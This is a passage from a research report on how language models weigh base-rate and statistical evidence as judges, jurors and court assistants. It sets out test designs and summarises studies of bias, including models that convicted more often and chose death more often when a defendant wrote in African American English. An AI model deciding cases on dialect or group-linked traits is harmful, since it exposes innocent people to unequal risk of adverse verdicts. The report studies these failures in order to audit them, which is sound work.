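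The number of scenarios therefore matters more than the number of runs. With 20 different scenarios and ten runs of each version, the experimenter still has 200 runs per kind of evidence, but can now calculate a separate verdict gap for each scenario. Suppose these gaps average 0.50 and have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the average is

0.30 / √20 ≈ 0.067,

and the 95 per cent interval, with a small allowance for having only 20 scenarios, runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. It is wider than before, but it says something about scenarios of this kind in general. The individual gaps are informative too, since an average of 0.50 might mean that the model respects the distinction completely in ten scenarios and ignores it in the other ten. Even 20 scenarios are not independent if all of them are the same story with the names changed. The human studies share this weakness, because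 Wells, Arkes and Niedermeier all relied on Mrs. Prob's dog.

A model that holds Blue Bus liable in 20 per cent of runs is giving inconsistent answers to the same case, whereas the 8.2 per cent of Wells's jurors who held it liable simply disagreed with the other jurors. A judge would normally see only one of the model's answers. In a court that used this model, about one defendant in five would get an adverse recommendation on a bare base rate, and chance would decide which one. The experimenter should therefore report the rate on the base-rate version as well as the gap.

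### Scenarios the model has not read

A model might answer the blue bus case correctly only because it memorized the answer from its training data. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, call this problem contamination, meaning that the same material appears in both the training data and the test data. In their example, the original GPT-4 could solve most problems published on a programming competition website before September 2021, when the model's training data ended, but not the later ones.

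The blue bus, the prison yard and the gatecrashers appear throughout the legal and philosophical literature, so a test should include them mainly for comparison. If a model acquits Jones but convicts in a new case with the same structure, it has probably learned the usual answer to his case rather than a rule about base rates. A new case might concern 100 night workers at a warehouse, 99 of whom entered false hours in a shared log. Nothing shows which worker was honest, and the state prosecutes one of the 100. In the matched version, half the workers entered false hours, and a camera system that is right about 99 per cent of guilty workers and 99 per cent of innocent ones identifies the defendant as guilty. The probability of guilt is 0.99 in both versions.

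Changing the setting may not be enough to rule out memorization. Kapoor and colleagues write that "memorization is a spectrum", and a model can do well on a new problem because it has seen similar ones. The drone scenario differs from the blue bus problem only in its vehicles. A harder version would leave the flight share in a spreadsheet attached to the file, or have a manager mention that "most of what you see up there is ours". The experimenter should also keep the new scenarios unpublished, since later models may otherwise be trained on them.

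Real case files create a similar problem. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review by Medvedeva and others, which found that in most papers claiming to predict court decisions, researchers had given the program the text of the final judgment, which contains the outcome. A test built from real trials must exclude whatever the court wrote after reaching its verdict, including any description of the evidence that reflects the verdict.

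### Different laws, different right answers

A model that always rejected statistical evidence would pass the basic test but get much of the law wrong. Some scenarios should therefore be modelled on *Tyson Foods* and *Sindell*, in which courts accepted a figure about a group. The answer form should also offer more than "liable" and "not liable", so that a model can divide damages as the court did in *Sindell*.

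The correct verdict can also change with the country while the evidence stays the same. Scots law does not allow a conviction on the evidence of a single witness, so a model applying it should acquit in both versions of a criminal pair where the only evidence is a base rate in one and one eyewitness in the other. The verdict gap would be zero even for a model that respects the distinction. The same pair in an English court should produce a gap. Comparing the two results would show whether the model applies the law it is given or rejects statistical evidence regardless of the law.

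Lawyers from each jurisdiction should write down the expected answers before anyone runs the model. If they disagree about a case, as they might over epidemiological evidence after *Sienkiewicz*, testers can still use it to observe how the model behaves, but they should not score the model's answer as right or wrong.

### Changing the wording, the name and the record

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answer. Kapoor and colleagues report that reordering the worked examples in a prompt can change a model's performance by more than ten percentage points. They also describe a study in which ChatGPT mostly gave left-leaning answers when given political statements as multiple-choice questions. When other researchers repeated the study, the models usually declined to give an opinion.

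An experimenter should present each case in several ways. The model might act as a juror, a judge or a clerk, and "liable" might come before or after "not liable" in the list of answers. Refusals should be counted separately from verdicts. If a model refused more often when the evidence was a percentage, counting each refusal as a verdict for the defendant would create a verdict gap even if the model's actual verdicts did not differ.

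Testing whether a model relies on an unstated base rate requires a case file without statistics, and all of these versions include them. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* offers a precedent. It repeated a human mock-jury experiment with three language models, varying the defendant's race and social status among other things. A test of unstated base rates could take a burglary file with one eyewitness and change only the defendant's name, the district he lives in or his criminal record. It should use several names for each ethnic group, since a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

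Odds give a convenient measure of the effect. Suppose the model puts the probability of guilt at 0.80 when the man has no record and at 0.95 when he has one. The odds are 4 to 1 in the first case and 19 to 1 in the second, so the record has multiplied them by

19 / 4 = 4.75.

If the eyewitness testimony had a likelihood ratio of 4, the model would have given the record slightly more weight than the testimony. The multiplier for a name should be 1. The right multiplier for a record in an American federal court depends on whether the record is in the file for a purpose that Rule 404 allows. The experimenter could also tell the model to ignore the record and see whether the multiplier falls to 1.

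A model may also change its probability of guilt but not its verdict, or the reverse, so this test too needs to include questions about both. A change from 0.80 to 0.90 might leave every verdict at "not guilty" and still affect how a judge reads the rest of the file.

### A memo for a judge

Most research on predicting judgments asks a model for something close to a one-word verdict on a paragraph of facts, which courts seldom ask of an assistant. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examined 140 papers on legal uses of these models. Almost all of those on judgment prediction treated it as sorting cases into categories such as guilty and not guilty, and only a quarter included any legal reasoning. Kelsall and colleagues argue that such studies neglect the institutions and working practices in which lawyers would use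 the models.

A more realistic test would give the model a file of ordinary length and ask for a memo on whether the owner of the greenhouse has proved her case. The flight share might appear on one page and the failed identification on another. Lawyers who did not know the purpose of the test could mark the memos. They would check whether each memo points out that only the flight share connects Kestrel with this particular drone, whether it gets the probability right, and what it recommends. A memo can recommend a finding against Kestrel on its first page and mention the weakness on its third, so the lawyers should mark the warning and the recommendation separately.

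A model's short answers may not predict its memos. Kelsall and colleagues describe a study in which models identified illegal hate speech well when they only had to classify it, but did worse and invented more when they also had to explain their answers. With base rates, models might instead do better when they explain, since writing out the evidence could make it obvious that nothing ties Kestrel to the accident.

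The test needs another variation for Shenzhen, where judges decide first and the model then drafts the reasons. The experimenter could tell the model that the judge intends to find against Kestrel and ask it for a draft. A useful assistant would warn the judge that the flight share is the only evidence of whose drone it was. A model might pass every other part of the test and still write a fluent judgment without that warning, because nobody had asked it whether the evidence was sufficient.

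The last step would be to measure the memos' effect on verdicts directly, by comparing judges who read the file with the memo to judges who read it without. An assistant that reports a probability of 0.8 and makes no recommendation might still lead judges to find against Kestrel more often. Kapoor and colleagues think that watching professionals use these tools in their daily work is likely to be more informative than benchmark scores, though it costs more.

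### What a pass would mean

To pass, a model would have to give correct probabilities, reject base rates alone as proof of guilt, and accept credible witness testimony and DNA evidence. It would have to do this in unfamiliar scenarios and with differently worded prompts. Passing would be good evidence that its verdicts depend on the kind of evidence as well as the probability of guilt, and do not result from a mistake about base rates or a general tendency to reject numerical evidence.

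The result would be weaker evidence about why the model reached its verdict. A model might find for Kestrel because the flight share would have been the same whoever was responsible, because it is easy to imagine that one of Marlin's drones was responsible, or because it has learned that cases with this structure end that way. The defence lawyer's suggestion about a second bus helps to separate the first two explanations. If an unsupported suggestion like this changes the model's verdict in a case with a good witness, but not the probability it assigns to the defendant's being responsible, the model is probably responding to how easily it can produce an alternative story. Such variations can rule out some explanations, but they cannot show that a model has a concept of individualized evidence.

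Kapoor and colleagues use the term "construct validity" to mean whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They object to treating a high score on the bar exam as a sign that a model can do a lawyer's job, partly because a model can reach the right answer by shortcuts that would not work elsewhere. Similarly, passing a test of short vignettes about drones would not show that a model can find the one base rate that matters in a thousand-page file, or that it would ignore a defendant's address when neither side had mentioned crime statistics.

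A failure must be interpreted just as carefully, because someone who accepts the threshold view would expect a good model to find against Kestrel in both versions and would see the verdict gap as the error. Tripp describes the Wells effect this way, as a mistake that jurors need help to avoid. Courts would have to decide which pattern they want, since the test can only show which one a model follows.

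Testers would also have to know how judges use the model. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies do not publish how people use their systems, which makes it hard to choose realistic prompts. This is especially a problem when judges use commercial models on their own initiative, as many do in Brazil. A court with its own system could build test cases from records of judges' requests, with the names removed.

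## How do language models use base rates about people?

No one appears to have published results from a full matched-pair test of a language model. Researchers have studied parts of the test, mostly outside a courtroom setting. They have tested whether models can use a base rate given in the prompt, and whether traits associated with a group change a model's judgement of a person when the prompt gives no base rate.

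### A surgeon, a pilot and Person X

The experiments closest to the legal distinction are about jobs rather than crimes. In 2019, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji found that people use the share of doctors who are men when making their own estimates, but think badly of anyone else who does so. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated this work on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in five experiments with more than 5,000 trials. The model versions were from August 2024 and February 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

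In one experiment, researchers told language models that a man and a woman worked at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked each model to estimate the chance that the man was the doctor, then told it that one of the two had performed surgery and asked again. They also asked it to estimate how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery, so that they could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the correct answer from the model's own estimates. Before the clue, GPT-4o's median estimate that the man was the doctor was 73 per cent and Claude's was about 67 per cent, so both used the gender base rate. After the clue, both came close to the Bayesian answer.

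The main experiment asked the model for its own estimate and its judgement of someone else in a single conversation. The model first solved a problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated trivia questions, it read a similar problem in which a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and a "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. It then rated Person X's statement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. People in the original study had given median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1. Claude rated the statement 1 for both fairness and justness in all 840 of its conversations.

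Claude's low opinion of Person X also affected how it divided money. In a game with hypothetical payments, it gave nothing to Person X if they thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents if they thought the man and the woman were equally likely to be one. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases. The comparison with people is less clear than the main experiment suggests. When people judged Person X without first solving the pilot problem, their median rating was 1.75, slightly lower than GPT-4o's 2, although their average rating was higher than GPT-4o's.

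### Is this hypocrisy?

Vitali and Banaji think the model's ratings contradict its own estimate, because it had just made an equivalent judgement in the same conversation. They consider the objection that the model might suspect Person X of prejudice, or might have learned that such remarks are taboo, but reply that this holds whatever produced the ratings.

A person can estimate a probability and still object to using it against an individual. A judge, for example, can put the probability of a defendant's guilt at 0.99 from statistics alone and still refuse to convict. If the models were making a similar distinction, their ratings would be a sign that they respect the legal rule.

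The ratings do not fit that reading well. A model that made the same distinction should have rated Person X's statement accurate but unfair. Both models rated it both unfair and inaccurate, and Claude gave it the lowest possible accuracy rating 99.6 per cent of the time. Person X also only stated the probability, and nobody lost a job or a lawsuit because of it.

A simpler explanation is that Person X was wrong on the models' own figures. In 99 to 100 per cent of trials in the hospital experiment, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. Suppose instead that doctors are 20 times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, and that the man starts with a 73 per cent chance of being the doctor. If the man operated, the odds that he is the doctor are

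20 × (0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 54,

or 98 per cent. If the woman operated, the odds that she is the doctor are

20 × (0.27 / 0.73) ≈ 7.4,

or 88 per cent. Person X would then be right that gender still matters. But if nurses never operate, whoever performed the surgery is certainly the doctor, and gender makes no difference.

The models' estimates were close to this. GPT-4o's were about 96 per cent for a man who had operated and 95 per cent for a woman, and Claude's were 98 and 99. In the half of the conversations where Claude first estimated how many nurses operate, it answered 100 per cent all 210 times, for both men and women. When another experiment asked the models directly, both chose "equally likely" every time. The models used the base rate before the clue and almost entirely dropped it afterwards, which is consistent with rejecting what Person X said. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against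 people, because 93 per cent of them also chose "equally likely" even though they thought that some nurses perform surgery.

This explanation does not cover every result. The models also gave low ratings to a Person X who thought that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same, or that a man who had put out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter than a woman who had. People who are not butchers sometimes carve pigs, so the base rate should matter there. The experimenters did not ask the models for their own estimates in these cases, so we cannot tell whether the models contradicted themselves. People rated Person X less harshly for these jobs than for doctors, while the models gave low ratings for all of them. This suggests that the models were applying a learned disapproval of generalizations about gender more than calculating probabilities.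 A model that does this might acquit Jones but also deny that he is probably guilty.

A better test would have Person X say, before anyone mentions surgery, that the man is more likely to be the doctor. Both models gave that answer themselves, so a low rating for accuracy would contradict their own answer. A low rating only for fairness would be closer to the courts' position.

### When the prompt states the base rate

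Current models make very few mistakes when a prompt sets out the numbers clearly. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new problems in which a test gives a positive result and the model has to estimate the chance that the result is right. In one version, the test detects 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If only 1 per cent of cases are true, the odds after a positive result are

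(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.01 / 0.99) = 1/11,

a probability of about 8 per cent. With a base rate of 30 per cent, the same result gives 79 per cent. A model that neglected base rates would give much the same answer both times.

Jhang measured how much the models' answers changed with the base rate, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the change Bayes' theorem requires. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B all scored close to 1 and made only small errors. They did so well in the preliminary round that Jhang dropped the planned statistical tests for base-rate neglect.

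Those prompts presented the figures in a structured form. Jhang also gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B problems written as ordinary prose, with no separate reasoning step before the answer. GPT-4o-mini was off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 30. This was a pilot with four problems per condition, and neither model is a leading one. Still, a court file is mostly prose, so the near-perfect scores on structured prompts may not carry over to a base rate that a witness mentions in passing.

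Other studies also link better use of probability to more capable models and more reasoning. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models released in 2023 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs during a conversation, but improved drastically when they could reason at length and run code. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models in a simulated contest between prosecution and defence came close to Bayesian updating, but some deviations persisted even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

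*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found errors of judgement in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Its score combines base-rate problems with three other kinds of bias, so it cannot show how much those models neglect base rates.

If a current reasoning model acquits Jones, the reason is probably not an arithmetic mistake, at least when the prompt gives the numbers plainly.

### Traits that stand in for a group

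A model has a harder task when a file describes a person's traits but nobody says how much those traits predict. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this case with simulated patients. Each prompt described two patients by a set of numbers, and the model had to choose which patient should have priority. Some numbers always predicted medical risk. Others tended to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentioned, and the experimenters set how much these group-linked numbers predicted risk, if at all.

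To measure how much a model relies on group-linked numbers, Wu and Xiao replaced those of one patient with the values the patient would have had in the other group, then recorded how much the model's probability of choosing that patient changed. They also showed the model 80 earlier patients with their risk scores and, as a benchmark, fitted an ordinary statistical method to the same 80 patients.

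The benchmark method ignored the group-linked numbers when they had no predictive value, but all four models relied on them. The table shows the change in percentage points when the prompt presented the same information as plain numbers, as levels from 1 to 4, or as arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Plain numbers | Levels 1 to 4 | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
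| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Every model relied more on levels than on codes, although for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The models therefore seem to rely on levels partly because they treat a higher number as a sign of greater need.

The models also adjusted too little when the group-linked numbers became informative. As the numbers' predictive value rose, the benchmark's reliance on them went from zero to 23 points, while DeepSeek's barely changed, going from 24 to 21. DeepSeek's reliance was therefore entirely unjustified when the numbers were uninformative and about right when they were most predictive. GPT-5.6 Terra adjusted somewhat more than the other three models in a repeated measurement, but still much less than the benchmark. Checking how often the models ranked patients correctly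 did not reliably reveal these problems.

Wu and Xiao recommend that auditors start with ordered fields such as income bands and neighbourhood deprivation scores. In a criminal file, such fields might include a deprivation score for the defendant's district or a count of previous arrests. The experiment was about medical priority and used mostly artificial data, so applying the result to verdicts is an inference. With real hospital records, swapping unordered categories such as the patient's insurer changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's average choice by only 0.2 points.

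Better calibration would not answer Di Bello and O'Neil's objection to profile evidence. They object that such evidence exposes some innocent people to a greater risk of conviction than others, and a model that weighted each trait exactly by its predictive value would still create that unequal risk.

### Convicting on dialect

The best-known evidence that group cues can change a model's verdict comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their imaginary trials, the defendant was charged with an unspecified crime. The only evidence was a short text by the defendant in either African American English or standard American English, with no mention of race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

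The models chose conviction for 68.7 per cent of the texts in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those in standard English. (T5 took no part in this experiment, because its vocabulary lacks the words "acquitted" and "convicted".) The dialect multiplied the odds of a conviction by

(0.687 / 0.313) / (0.621 / 0.379) ≈ 1.34,

when the right multiplier was 1. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed murder and the model chose between life imprisonment and death. It chose death for 27.7 per cent of the texts in African American English and 22.8 per cent of the others. Yet when Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the descriptions were positive.

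The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to words such as "convicted" and "acquitted", which is not a realistic trial. The models favoured conviction most of the time in either dialect, with no evidence of any crime. It is also unclear whether they were applying a base rate, because the adjectives that the older models linked most strongly with the dialect included "lazy" and "stupid", which are stereotypes and not crime statistics. However, an unstated base rate would affect a defendant in much the same way.

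Those models are all obsolete now, but later studies have found similar associations in newer ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression. The models rated tweets in African American English less favourably than equivalent tweets in standard English. The gap grew when a prompt contained both versions, which matters if a court asks a model to compare two witnesses. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, whereas the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested were more favourable when race was explicit.

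Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, studied ten models with downloadable weights. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both led the models to assign higher probabilities to negative words about a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The effects were only modestly larger than those of a trivial difference, such as liking red instead of blue, and sometimes both words in a pair of opposites, such as "loud" and "quiet", became more probable. In Dutch, almost all the models in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) rated speakers of Straattaal, a stigmatized variety, more stereotypically than speakers of the standard language.

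### From associations to decisions

A language model can associate a dialect with an insult without this changing its decisions. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite real complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles meant to suggest writers who differed in age, location, education and social class. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a model called Jev then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. In the main test, the share who got money differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. Changing a relevant fact had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style.

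The risk was greater for individual complainants, because two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. For Jev, most of this variation came from chance differences in wording and similar noise, and very little came from the type of person the style suggested. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and class, but reversed two of Jev's. Rewriting would also be dangerous in court because it may change important facts. Two other models checked a sample of the rewritten complaints, and one found such changes in 3.3 per cent of them and the other in 11.7 per cent.

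Studies of medical advice have had different results. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of race, sex and age in a user's writing changed models' medical advice and salary recommendations. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases of patients in pain. They stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. Their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids, so they do not claim to have proved the models unbiased.

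The results may be mixed partly because the model had more information in some studies than in others. The complaints and pain cases included many relevant facts, while the imaginary trials gave it little besides the defendants' dialect. If so, group cues would do the most harm in cases with little other evidence, where an innocent defendant most needs the court to disregard them.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the patients in Wu and Xiao's experiment came with useful medical data and the models still relied on empty fields. Training may have reduced models' reliance on obvious signs of race, such as a name, but not on ordinary-looking numbers that vary with race. Wu and Xiao found some support for this when the prompt included no earlier patients. Relabelling the empty fields with terms about neighbourhood and occupation, instead of medical terms, reduced all four models'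 reliance on them by 7 to 21 points. Part of the drop had another cause, since a high "community health index" suggests less need for care, not more. But if training did have this effect, an auditor who changed only a defendant's name might find no effect, even though the deprivation score for his district still counted against him.

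## How do language models weigh evidence as judges and jurors?

Researchers have asked language models for many thousands of verdicts, but apparently never for one that had to rest on a base rate alone. The published experiments use more ordinary evidence, such as an accuser's testimony or an expert's opinion. They still show how readily models convict, whether models' verdicts follow from their own estimates of guilt, and how strictly models apply legal rules. These tendencies affect what a model would probably do with Jones.

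### A bullet and a traffic stop

The closest experiment is *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025), which gave GPT-4o a case that Garrett and colleagues had tested on people in 2020. In the case, a masked man fired a gun into the floor of a convenience store during a failed robbery. Two days later, police stopped the defendant in a routine traffic check and took a 9-mm handgun from him. A firearm examiner compared the bullet from the store with one fired from this gun. There was no other evidence. After receiving standard instructions on reasonable doubt, the model gave both a verdict and the probability that the defendant had fired the shot, and rated the evidence's credibility.

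The examiner's conclusion came in seven wordings. In half of the runs, a defence lawyer cross-examined the examiner, who relied on personal judgement and claimed never to make errors. In half of the runs, the model first read material from a 2016 report by a U.S. presidential advisory council. The council had found only one well-designed study of firearm examiners, and its results were consistent with a false match rate as high as 1 in 46. With 200 runs of each combination, there were 5,600 responses.

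GPT-4o convicted in 525 of them, or 9.4 per cent, while 50.4 per cent of the people in the original experiment convicted. The table also shows GPT-4o's conviction rate in the runs with neither cross-examination nor the report, which readers can calculate from the published counts.

| Examiner's conclusion | GPT-4o's average probability | GPT-4o's convictions, all runs | GPT-4o's convictions, no cross-examination or report | People's convictions |
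|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 40% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Gun "cannot be excluded" | 51% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Markings consistent, general features in "complete agreement" | 59% | 6% | 24% | 55% |
| Match, meaning "more likely than not" the same gun | 61% | 10% | 38% | 60% |
| Match, with no qualification | 62% | 12% | 49% | 61% |
| Match, to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 61% | 19% | 73% | 55% |
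| Match, in the U.S. Department of Justice's wording | 63% | 19% | 76% | 62% |

The overall conviction rate of 9.4 per cent makes the model look much more cautious than it was. Cross-examination, which had barely affected people, cut the number of convictions from 521 to 4. The report cut it from 524 to 1. Nearly all the convictions therefore came from the quarter of the runs in which nobody had questioned the examiner's methods. In those runs, GPT-4o convicted 52 per cent of the time on the five stronger wordings, not far below the human rates of 55 to 62 per cent.

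Some of the convictions are hard to defend. An examiner who says only that the bullet "more likely than not" came from the defendant's gun has not come close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, yet GPT-4o convicted on that wording in 38 per cent of the unchallenged runs. (The examiner also said that he had identified the bullet, and the model may have given that more weight than the qualification.)

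The case also resembles a cold hit with a weak match, because only the comparison connects the defendant with the robbery. Suppose that there are 1,000 pistols of this type in the area, each equally likely to be the robber's. If the examiner always recognizes the right gun but wrongly matches 1 in 46 of the others, the odds that the defendant's gun fired the bullet are

46 × (1 / 999) ≈ 0.046,

a probability of about 4 per cent. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability would be about 91 per cent. GPT-4o's estimates of around 60 per cent are thus reasonable only on particular assumptions about the examiner's error rate and the number of guns, neither of which was in the basic file. A model could neglect a base rate here without any percentage in front of it to neglect.

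### Verdicts that follow a cut-off

In the human bus experiments, equal probabilities led to very different verdicts, depending on the kind of evidence. One of the firearm results looks similar. GPT-4o gave an average probability of about 61 per cent for both "ballistic certainty" and "more likely than not", but it convicted almost twice as often on the first wording.

A single cut-off could produce this difference, because the estimates varied more with one wording than the other. Their standard deviation was 17.6 percentage points for "ballistic certainty" and 14.2 for "more likely than not", so more of the estimates for the first wording were very high. If the estimates followed a bell curve and the model convicted whenever its estimate exceeded 79 per cent, it would have convicted in about 16 per cent of the runs with the first wording and 11 per cent with the second. The actual rates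 were 19 and 10 per cent. For all seven wordings, the rate predicted by this cut-off is within three percentage points of the actual rate.

This is only a rough check, because the estimates did not closely follow a bell curve. The model also gave its verdict and probability in the same answer, which may have led it to keep the two consistent. But the results give no reason to think that GPT-4o did anything other than compare its estimate with a threshold.

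A model that worked this way would convict Jones, because 0.99 is well above 0.79. The cut-off is also low for a criminal trial. By the cost formula behind the threshold view, it would be right only if convicting an innocent person were

0.79 / 0.21 ≈ 3.8

times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, while Blackstone's ratio was ten. However, all seven wordings describe the same kind of evidence, an expert's comparison of two bullets. A model could apply a cut-off to expert testimony and still treat a share of a group differently, as most of Wells's jurors did.

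### One accuser or five

Models were also less likely than people to convict in a sexual assault case, although they rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues (2025) gave an eight-page trial transcript to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Across 2,304 responses, the models put the probability of guilt at about 64 per cent on average and convicted 21 per cent of the time. People who had read the same material averaged 59 per cent and convicted 49 per cent of the time.

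On the threshold view, the models were closer to the law than the people were, since a 64 per cent chance of guilt is far below any figure that judges or scholars have proposed for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The differences between models are also consistent with a threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates averaged 62 per cent with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, so few of them can have reached a high threshold. o1's estimates were higher and varied much more. Claude's odds of convicting a low-status defendant were between 1 and 2 per cent of o1's.

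The number of accusers had by far the largest influence on the verdict. When the transcript mentioned five alleged victims instead of one, the odds of conviction were 18 times as high. The models also rated the extent to which the defendant would commit sexual assault "in a wide variety of situations". This rating rose with the number of accusers and was associated with a higher probability of guilt. The rating measures something close to Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi's generic hypothesis, so they would object to using the rating as proof of a particular assault.

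Five accusers can also be good evidence because five people are less likely than one to have all independently lied or been mistaken about the same man. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replacing the four extra accusers with a statistic about men of the defendant's type that raised the probability of guilt by the same amount. If the conviction rate rose just as much, the model would be treating the statistic as equal to testimony.

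The defendant's race had a smaller effect, but nothing in the evidence could justify it. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, and White defendants also fared worse in the human experiment. The models rated White defendants as more typical sex offenders, and Sun and colleagues found that this accounted for part of the difference. We would expect roughly this result if an unstated base rate, or a stereotype that works like one, had influenced the verdicts. But the models supplied both the ratings and the estimates of guilt, so whatever raised the estimates may simply have raised the ratings too.

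The effect of a defendant's social status depended on how the researchers presented the transcripts. When the models saw one transcript at a time, they convicted a dentist slightly more often than a landscaper. When o1 saw both versions together and had to choose which defendant was more likely to be guilty, it picked the landscaper. An auditor who used only one of these methods could report a bias in the wrong direction.

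### Respect for the standard of proof, or caution?

A model may convict rarely because it applies the reasonable doubt standard carefully, or because it avoids harsh conclusions about people whatever the standard of proof. Pompedda and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but acknowledge that such a low conviction rate could make models hard to use in real courts.

Testing the same evidence under the civil standard of proof would help show whether a model respects the legal standard or is merely cautious. Suppose the accuser in the sexual assault case sued for damages, and the model again put the probability that the assault happened at 64 per cent. A model that respected the civil standard would usually find for the accuser, while a merely cautious one would still refuse to. Neither juror experiment included a civil version.

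Evidence from prosecutors' work suggests that models do not generally avoid harsh conclusions. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, researchers used a widely available ChatGPT model to write more than 140,000 legal memos on real police reports of common low-level offences. They expected to find racial bias but instead found that the model leaned towards prosecution by default. The law requires less evidence to charge someone than to convict, so a model could recommend charges as a prosecutor and acquittal as a juror without contradiction. But a general tendency to avoid harming suspects should have appeared in the memos too. Caution seems to depend at least partly on the role that the prompt assigns. A court assistant that drafts judgments for a judge who has already decided to convict has a role more like the prosecutor's than the juror's.

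The choice of model can matter even more than the role. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five leading models whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity came up and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. If models can disagree that much about a textbook question of contract law, results from GPT-4o are weak evidence of how another company's model would treat a base rate.

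A model that passed this test might still be following the threshold view, in which case it would hold Blue Bus liable because of its share of the buses.

### When the order of the evidence matters

Under Bayes' theorem, the order in which evidence arrives cannot change the result. A court gets the same odds of guilt whether it multiplies first by the likelihood ratio of the incriminating evidence or by that of the exonerating evidence. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 behave this way. They used six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part. The models rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the runs, they also gave a rating after the first part. The table compares their average final ratings with those of Polish judges, prosecutors,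 defence lawyers and laypeople.

| | Ends with exonerating evidence | Ends with incriminating evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o, after an earlier rating | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2, after an earlier rating | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| People, one rating | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| People, after an earlier rating | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The evidence presented last had more influence on GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people. This effect was about as strong in GPT-4o as in people, and much weaker in GPT-5.2. An earlier rating also raised GPT-4o's final rating, whichever part of the evidence came first, although it added no information. In people, an earlier rating instead tended to strengthen the effect of the most recent evidence.

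Bessis and colleagues then told the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their answers. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about a third of a point but did not remove it. The other two instructions did not reliably change it.

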